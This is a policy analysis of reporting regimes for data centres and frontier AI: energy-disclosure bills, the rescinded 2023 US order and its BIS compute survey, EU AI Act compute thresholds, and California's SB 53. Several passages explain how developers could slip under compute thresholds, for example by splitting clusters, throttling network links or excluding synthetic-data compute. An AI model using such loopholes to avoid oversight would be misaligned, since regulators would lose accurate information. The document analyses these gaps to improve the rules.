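
Two bills would give the public figures for named sites. The table sets them beside EIA's survey and the Form 861 change.

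| Design | Who files | With whom | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Data centres of 1 MW or more | EIA | Totals and averages |
| Form 861 change | Utilities | EIA | Electricity sold to data centres |
| Barragán-Beyer bill | AI data centres above 50 MW | EPA | Site reports, minus confidential commercial information |
| Vindman bill | Data centre operators | EIA | Site details, including owners and secrecy agreements |

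Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in June 2026. The bill would require any facility, or connected group of facilities, to report its environmental impacts to EPA each year if it houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). A 2024 Senate version would have made reporting voluntary.

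Counting connected buildings together is sensible because operators might otherwise split a campus into 45 MW pieces. Limiting coverage to AI makes less sense, because the strain on the grid is the same whether the servers train a model or store photos.

Enforcement would be lenient. EPA would first ask a late operator to correct the problem, and could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing six months after it was due. The bill doesn't specify the size of the penalty and gives EPA no extra money. It would assign the work to an agency that is trying to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting. The exemption for confidential commercial information could become very broad unless EPA decides in advance which items qualify, as it did for greenhouse gas data.

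Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the tougher Data Center Oversight Act in late October. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that EIA would collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centres. Operators would disclose each site's owners, its energy and water use, and any supply costs that could be passed on to other customers. They would also disclose whether the owners had signed secrecy agreements with public officials, whether union workers built the site, and whether it is within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park.

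Vindman's bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. EPA went years without using its daily fines under the greenhouse gas programme, so the size of the fine probably matters less than whether EIA would ever impose one. Enforcement is also an awkward job for a statistical agency, because EIA would promise companies confidentiality on one form and threaten them with fines and publication on another, for much the same figures. The bill would work better with a regulator in charge.

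Other members of Congress have picked other agencies:

- Senator Durbin's office's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency*, the text of an amendment, would have operators report to their state, or to federal agencies where the state has no programme. It counts all energy a data centre consumes on site, so private gas turbines would not escape. A Senate bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4213, also sends reports to the states.
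- Congresswoman Scholten's office's *Congresswoman Scholten Introduces Two Data Center Accountability Bills* (2026) proposes an annual survey by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.
- Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, would have the Energy Department report to Congress on large data centres that get federal support or fast-track permits, according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*.

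If Congress passed several of these bills, a company could have to report slightly different numbers to different agencies for the same building. The bills' thresholds use different measures. A site with 45 MW of computing equipment and a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 draws 54 MW, so it is above a 50 MW threshold based on total load but below one based on IT capacity.

A bill by Representative Suhas Subramanyam would first have the Energy Department and the government's standards institute, NIST, develop common ways to measure data centres' energy and water use. The House science committee approved it by 34 votes to 1 in June (Davidson 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). The EU's first round of reporting, which included impossible capacity figures, is a good argument for starting with common measurements.

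Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles her bill.

### State laws

States have moved faster on who pays for the grid than on disclosure. Texas has two laws in force that require individual sites to report information for managing the grid. A 2023 law requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the state's utility commission. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility what backup generators they have and whether they have requested similar service elsewhere in Texas, which helps planners avoid counting one project twice. Neither law created a public register of each site's energy use.

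Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a Pennsylvania bill that would require every data centre in the state to report its energy and water use to the environmental department each year. The water data would include the source, the amount used for cooling, and the highest daily demand in each month. Peak daily demand is the most useful of these figures for a town, because a water system can fail on a single hot day even when the annual total looks manageable. A second Pennsylvania bill would require developers to notify the department before they apply for permission, so that officials can check the water supply first.

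### Secrecy agreements with local officials

An annual report comes after a data centre has opened, but residents have the most influence earlier, when the council votes on the site. At that stage, officials are often bound by a non-disclosure agreement with the developer. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. Contracts between data centres and utilities are also often confidential, as Senator Warren's office notes.

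These agreements are exemptions that no legislature enacted. A factory must justify a trade secret claim to EPA, but a developer needs only the signature of a county official who wants the tax revenue.

Developers have one decent reason for secrecy, because landowners raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company is buying. But this reason no longer applies once the company has bought the land or an option on it, which is normally well before the final vote. Pima County, Arizona, has a rule that fits this timing. All nondisclosure agreements lapse 90 days before a public body votes, and the details become public, according to the AI Now Institute. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, went further and barred its officials and staff from signing nondisclosure agreements on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

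Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against nondisclosure agreements between data centre companies and public officials. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that only Delaware's had cleared the legislature by August 2026. In Congress, *Landsman Leads New Bill Requiring Big Tech to Pay for Data Centers*, from Congressman Landsman's office, describes a ban on such agreements with elected officials, while Vindman would allow them but make companies disclose that they exist. Disclosure alone would let residents know that their council had signed an agreement, which might be enough to make some councillors refuse to sign, but it would not tell residents how much power or water the site will need before the council votes.

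## The US order of 2023 on reporting training runs and computing clusters

Form EIA-872 and the energy bills would show the US government how much electricity a data centre uses, but very little about what its chips compute. The only federal measure that has required reports on computing itself is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the largest AI models and from anyone with a computing cluster above a certain size. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

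### Who had to report, and what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set separate reporting duties for model developers and for anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster. If one firm rented another's chips, both would have to report. Another provision would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

The developers' duty covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Such dangers are hard to predict before a model is trained, so the order used training compute as a stand-in. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the reporting threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a figure that later American laws on frontier AI also use. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data,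 such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

A cluster had to meet three conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- its "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for AI training was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

Two machines are "transitively" connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct cable. Meeting the capacity condition would take 50,000 of the chips in the earlier worked example, which are rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and would together draw about 70 MW. At 35% of its rated speed, such a cluster would take 33 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 40,000 chips would be too small for the cluster duty but could pass the model threshold in about 41 days, so the model duty could still apply.

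Cluster holders had to report where each cluster was and its total computing power. Developers had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

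Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to influence real or virtual events or to copy itself.

The order used a model's total training compute to determine who had to file, but did not list that figure among the things to report. Only the cluster reports had to contain a figure for computing power.

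### A Korean War law as the legal basis

An executive order instructs officials but cannot by itself make a private company file a report. Commerce therefore relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to help the president steer industry towards defence needs. Section 705, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports and inspect records and premises to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress clarified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

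The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, has long used this power to survey industries such as rocket propulsion and printed circuit boards. It argued that makers of missiles, radar and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most capable models, how reliable those models were and how well companies protected them from theft.

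The same section bars officials from publishing any answer that the president deems confidential, or that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it harms national defence. The rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* treat every survey answer as confidential from the start. An AI developer would not have had to give reasons for secrecy, unlike a factory that wants to withhold a chemical's name from the Toxics Release Inventory. A town worried about its grid or a researcher studying AI progress could not have argued for release, because the only test is harm to national defence.

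Customer contracts that keep figures private held back the EU's data centre register, but under the survey rules a non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a firm from answering. BIS also treats totals as inadequate when it has asked for specifics.

Section 705 of the Act does not require an emergency, although critics said Commerce was misusing an emergency power. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market campaign group, called the Act an inappropriate basis for rules on AI, which it did not consider an emergency. The harder legal question is whether open-ended reports on safety tests count as a study of industrial capacity. They may not, but BIS could also argue that they help it administer the rest of the Act.

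### The September 2024 proposal

Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) changed several of the order's definitions.

| | Order of 2023 | Proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
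| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |

"Without sparsity" rules out the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for calculations that skip zeros. The proposal also said that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which removes another possible factor-of-two error. But it did not specify a number format, so a cluster of the GB200 chips described earlier would reach the threshold at about 40,000 chips when rated on 16-bit numbers and about 20,000 when rated on 8-bit numbers.

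Dropping the single-site condition was sensible, because a company could otherwise have split its chips between neighbouring buildings to avoid reporting. It is less clear whether two distant sites would have counted as one cluster, since the text still referred to "data center networking". The higher network speed threshold would also have exempted some clusters, and a company could have stayed below it by slowing the link between two halves of a cluster, though this would have made training somewhat less efficient.

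Companies would have had to email BIS by the 15th of April, July, October and January if they had passed a threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions on the order's topics, with 30 days to reply. They would have had 14 days to correct incomplete filings and seven days to answer follow-up questions. After reporting once, a company would have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report before it could stop notifying BIS. The greenhouse gas rule has a similar condition for ending reporting.

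BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The proposal therefore mostly targeted the next generation of models.

### Objections from industry and others

Trade associations mainly objected to the paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided 5,000 hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each, which it called a maximum. That is the lowest possible average, because five companies would average 1,000 hours. The Chamber thought even 333 hours understated the work, since a report would involve engineers, red-teamers, lawyers and sales forecasters. It asked for annual reports. CCIA (2024) wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions, and SIIA (2024), which represents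 software companies, also raised concerns about quarterly reporting.

The hours are a lot for a government form, since an average BIS survey takes 11. But at the $57.78 an hour BIS uses for its surveys, 5,000 hours a year would cost the whole industry about $290,000. Engineers at AI companies earn far more, but even at ten times that rate, each of 15 companies would pay less than $200,000 a year. Annual reports would also have arrived too late to be much use, since a company can train and release a model within a few months.

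The technical objections were stronger. CCIA reasonably said that the proposal did not define a training run clearly enough. The definition covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including reinforcement learning, but did not state whether to add together the compute used in different stages. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on initial training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, each stage would be below the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed it. CCIA also asked for a standard questionnaire and a consistent way of counting compute, without which companies' answers might not be comparable.

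Both CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company would have to describe the same cluster again every quarter. According to the explanation published with the rule, a short notice would be enough if nothing had changed, but the draft regulation did not include that provision. CCIA also complained, reasonably, that email was a poor way to send some of the industry's most sensitive information.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the threshold itself because it could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first concern has held up well. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold, so Anthropic, a leading developer, could have released them without a training report, although it might still have had to report its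 clusters.

The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from a non-profit concerned with AI risk, supported the proposal but recommended adding a registry of large collections of chips and, eventually, security features on the chips to verify their location and use. BIS could then have checked companies' reports against a second source, which the proposal did not provide.

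Penalties were also weak. A company that wilfully failed to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year's imprisonment for the person responsible, or both. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, a law firm's commentary published on Mondaq, said it was unclear whether the rule would have "significant bite". BIS could have issued a subpoena and asked a court to enforce it, which would probably have worried a large company more than the fine.

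### One survey

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That day Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it as a requirement to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. She did not say what the government would do with the answers.

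The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published three days later, said that developers now had to share safety test results and report large clusters. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) suggests that this announcement referred to the one survey, although it sounded like a continuing duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called that survey a "pilot survey".

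Some companies did answer the survey, since BIS wrote in the proposal that it had collected information this way, but it did not say how many or which ones. Because BIS sent the survey to model developers, a cloud company that owned a large cluster but trained no models may not have received it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), an independent check on the order's first 90 days, found that Commerce had disclosed nothing about what companies reported, and could mark the requirement only as "in progress".

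In a 2025 statement to the White House budget office, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had carried out. The statement contains no results. BIS normally produces a final report within 12 to 18 months and publishes only combined figures, but it is not known to have published any from this survey.

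The proposed rule never took effect because Commerce never issued a final version. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, just over three months before Trump rescinded Biden's order. A second Trump order in January 2025, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, required officials to review everything done under Biden's. Commerce does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

### What secrecy protected and what it cost

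Defenders of the order had good reasons for keeping the reports within government. A company's description of how it guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and a list of a model's dangerous capabilities might help someone trying to misuse it. The reports were meant to inform defence officials, which did not require making them public. Stanford HAI criticised other gaps in what agencies disclosed but accepted that security concerns can justify disclosing less.

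This is a strong argument for keeping security measures and test results secret. It is weaker for basic facts that Commerce could have published without naming anyone, such as how many companies had answered and whether any cluster owners were among them. Total computing power is a harder case, because with at most 15 respondents, a company that knew its own figure could have estimated its rivals'.

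Because the compute reports were secret, nobody outside government had used them. Researchers, journalists and local campaigners therefore lost nothing when the reports stopped, and few people outside government had a reason to defend them. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, had thousands of defenders when EPA set out to loosen it.

Publishing the reports probably would not have saved the reporting requirement, though, because it rested on an executive order that Trump could revoke with a signature. No statute required the reports, and Commerce had not finished a rule like the one behind greenhouse gas reporting, which EPA has still not managed to repeal.

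The programme ended after one survey, so it also produced no time series to show whether training compute was growing or companies were improving their security. Almost no model had reached the threshold when BIS ran the survey. The answers could still serve as a starting point for a later register if officials kept them and the law let researchers see them.

Commerce could still have BIS send the same companies a new survey at any time, because Section 705 doesn't depend on Biden's order. The Trump administration has chosen voluntary cooperation instead. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives agencies early oversight of some advanced models without requiring a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This review is also secret. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026),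 a lawsuit the advocacy group filed in September, seeks the text of the review framework, the names of the participants and the review's legal authority.

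## Training compute in the EU AI Act and in US frontier AI laws

Like Biden's 2023 order, the frontier AI laws of California and New York use training compute only as a trigger. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer must publish safety documents but does not have to state the compute total. The EU's 2024 AI Act also uses compute as a trigger, but it requires developers to record the total for officials.

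### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its provider must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters, its test results and how many businesses use it.

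The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the run starts. The Commission should therefore learn of a model before it exists, which is unusually early for a reporting duty.

### How the Commission counts compute

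The total covers all computation used to improve the model before release, including initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text produced by another model). It excludes computation used later to serve customers.

The guidelines describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware and is the calculation in the earlier worked example: chips × seconds × rated speed × average utilisation. The second starts from the model. For a standard language model, it comes to roughly:

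Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more per parameter.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to estimate the model's training compute with both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At full speed, those chips would have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the two methods agree if the chips averaged 35% of full speed. The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under the American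 one.

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. The margin matters most near a threshold. With an estimate of 9 × 10^25, the true figure could be between 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, a range that includes the 10^26 threshold in US law.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Applying this rule requires knowing the original's total training compute, which most developers don't publish. If the modifying company can't find out the total, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold instead.

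### Who can see the EU file

A provider must document the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. This is a sensible allowance for companies that rent their chips, but an energy figure estimated this way cannot be used to check the compute figure.

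Providers have to give the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to a national authority only on request. Companies that build products on the model get a separate set of documents, which does not have to include compute. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, so an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may leave no official record of its compute.

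Officials who obtain the file must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. This is looser than the rule for the data centre register, which makes every site's figures confidential in advance. If someone asked the Commission for a model's compute total, it would probably refuse on commercial grounds, but it would have to consider the request.

The public gets a summary of the content used to train each model, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list suggests that a model's training compute passed 10^25 FLOP, but the list doesn't show by how much, and the Commission may have designated the model for other reasons.

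The Commission could not begin enforcing these duties until August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how carefully providers keep the files or whether AI Office staff read them.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, which addresses one of the industry's complaints about the 2024 federal proposal.

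When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, state how far outsiders took part in those assessments, and publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks. These requirements don't cover the size of the training run, where it took place or how much electricity it used.

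Legislators narrowed the bill to get it passed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation, so changing the compute threshold now requires new legislation.

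Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and all covered developers report serious safety incidents to it. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version lawmakers passed in 2025 relied partly on how much a company had spent on compute, but they have since rewritten it to follow California's text, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and similar publication requirements. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois also has a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident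 reporting.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's rewrite and the main bill in Congress, which borrows much of California's wording, support this claim. California's influence also spreads its gap on compute.

### How redactions work

California lets a developer redact its published documents without anyone's approval to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

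This rule is stronger than the fracking website's, which required no explanation, and weaker than the Toxics Release Inventory's, under which EPA receives the information a firm withholds from the public. It is also broader, because a factory can withhold only a chemical's identity, while an AI developer can redact anything in the report that fits one of the listed purposes. If legislators added training compute to the required contents, a developer could redact it as a trade secret as long as it gave a justification.

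METR found some of Anthropic's redactions difficult to describe clearly without revealing what the company wanted to hide. A developer could plausibly redact a compute total for the same reason Anthropic gave, that the information would help competitors, particularly if a rival could combine the total with the model's test scores to see how efficient the developer's methods were.

### The bills in Congress

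Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the 10^26 trigger and again includes compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

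The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Spending captures research and experiments that a training compute total misses. But the bill applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company could spend $10 billion on AI and stay outside the bill if each of its models took 9 × 10^25 operations.

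Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model. The registration form would cover their names, offices, owners and contact people, and Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed. Neither the form nor the public report on each model would include a compute figure.

The bill's redaction clause improves on California's because a developer would have to send Commerce an unredacted copy of any publication it had redacted. In the annual audit, auditors would see everything, although the developer could stop them from taking notes or copies. But the bill is inconsistent about which version of the audit report officials would receive. The section on audits has the developer give them the redacted report, while the general clause entitles them to the full one. This conflict should be resolved before the bill advances.

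A more serious defect is that Commerce could only raise the compute threshold. At least every two years, it would have to review the threshold, considering improvements in algorithms and hardware, and decide whether to raise it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The EU Act lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction.

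Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and makes federal law a minimum standard that states can exceed instead of a maximum (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

S. 5061, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the model weights and the software needed to run it. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill has no compute threshold. The bill covers any model, or system of models, that performs well on tasks posing serious security risks or "could be modified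 to" do so. A board at NIST would design the tests, and NIST would keep a public registry of covered models. Developers that refused access would face penalties of at least $100,000 a day, but the NSA could not block a release.

Covering models by their capabilities is more accurate in principle, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, and a developer may not know whether it is covered until close to release. Access to the weights would not reveal the training compute, because the agency could count the parameters but would also need the number of training tokens.

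| Law or bill | What triggers the duties | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | List of systemic-risk models, summary of training content |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Safety framework and a report on each covered model |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | Framework, model reports, redacted audits, list of large developers |
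| Warner's S. 5061 | Dangerous capabilities | Registry of frontier models |

Warner's other bill, S. 5054, would do more to help outsiders estimate compute. It would require data centres with a demand of 25 MW or more to report their electricity use, water use and backup generation every year, and the Energy Department and EPA to publish the reports. It would also void confidentiality agreements that prevented disclosure. Outsiders could use the electricity figures for named sites to estimate an upper limit on the computation done there, but they could not tell training from other uses.

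The federal proposal closest to a compute reporting requirement is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, and officials could not enforce a limit on it without regular compute figures, so the bill would probably create a reporting duty in effect. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

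### Models that fall below the threshold

All three triggers set at 10^26 can miss models that advance the frontier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below that figure, and Kaplan notes that some of them advanced the frontier. In California, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, but its general framework would remain compulsory if a single larger model made it a frontier developer.

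Bennear found a similar distortion in pollution data when Massachusetts plants dropped below the reporting threshold. Suppose a compute register listed every model above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in one year and a better one with 9 × 10^25 the next. The register would show the developer's training compute falling to zero, when it had fallen by a quarter.

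Missing reports are a worse problem for AI than for chemicals in one respect. A factory that falls below the threshold is usually using slightly less of the chemical, so the missing report concerns a slightly smaller hazard. A model that falls below the training compute threshold may be more capable than the one before it, because most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms, according to Kaplan. The unreported models could therefore be the ones regulators most want to know about.

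A model can also fall below a threshold because of how a law defines training compute. Suppose a model takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. Under the EU definition, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could plausibly report 9 × 10^25 and stay below the American threshold of 10^26.

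### Reinforcement learning, inference and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in general in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developments since then have mostly strengthened her argument. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, which can add a lot of skill for relatively few operations. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which looks much like ordinary use of the model and is harder to separate out in a company's records.

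Training compute totals also don't capture gains from inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer or by running many copies together. Two companies could train identical models and still have very different capabilities because one has ten times as many chips to run them on.

Kaplan's figures made the forum user backslashN pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. The pessimism is justified if monitoring starts at the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster a tenth of that size could consist of 5,000 chips, each rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and drawing 1.4 kW. At 35% utilisation, it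 would perform 10^26 FLOP in eleven months. It would draw 7 MW, far above the EU's 500 kW threshold for data centre reports, but those reports do not cover what the chips compute.

The usual reply is that compute only has to be a filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that decisions about those models should rest on other evidence. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, officials can check it against the chips and electricity used, and small companies can quickly tell that they are exempt.

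This is a good argument for having a compute threshold but a poor one for setting it at 10^26 operations, because that threshold misses some of the year's most advanced models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it, a power California lacks. A lower threshold covers more models that pose no danger, but the burden this creates depends on what the law then requires, and it is very small if developers only have to report a number they already have.

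Pretraining loss, the main rival measure, also misses reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text after its first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Companies often express it as perplexity, where a value of 3 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies use pretraining loss to pace themselves. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in response, and calls loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A compute total doesn't reflect better algorithms, as loss does, but it can include reinforcement learning.

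The largest omission from a per-model figure is the company's other computing. At 35% utilisation, a company with 1 GW of computing equipment like that in the 5,000-chip cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations a year, so a model trained with exactly 10^26 would account for less than 1% of that total. The rest would go to experiments, failed runs and customers. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is an argument for reporting a company's total compute, even if its largest training run reveals little.

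### What developers disclose without a law

Meta's disclosures about Llama 3.1 are an exception. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the researchers had changed many of the index's criteria. Still, several of the best-known developers also gave no information about energy use, emissions or water.

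*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) found that in May 2025 about 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, went through models with no environmental disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so the share could be different for the general public.

Companies that publish energy figures tend to choose the measure themselves. Google announced in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. This gives users an idea of the energy their own prompts use, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts does not give total energy use, because a small share of very long tasks may use most of the energy.

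Kaplan's statement about 10^26 similarly gives an upper limit for most of the models without naming them or giving a figure for any. Within a day, a commenter in backslashN's thread guessed that some of the Opus models were below 10^26 and the larger Mythos and Fable above it.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep an internal log of every job on its chips, recording the type of work, the user, the chip type, the chip-hours and the model involved, and publish totals from it. In their two example disclosures, research that makes models more capable takes 66% of compute in a company that isn't slowing down and 20% in one that is. They concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

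## What the cases share, and a compute report designed from them

Anyone drafting a compute reporting law can borrow from a dozen existing or proposed designs. In the table, a dash means that nothing in the research on that case depended on the feature.
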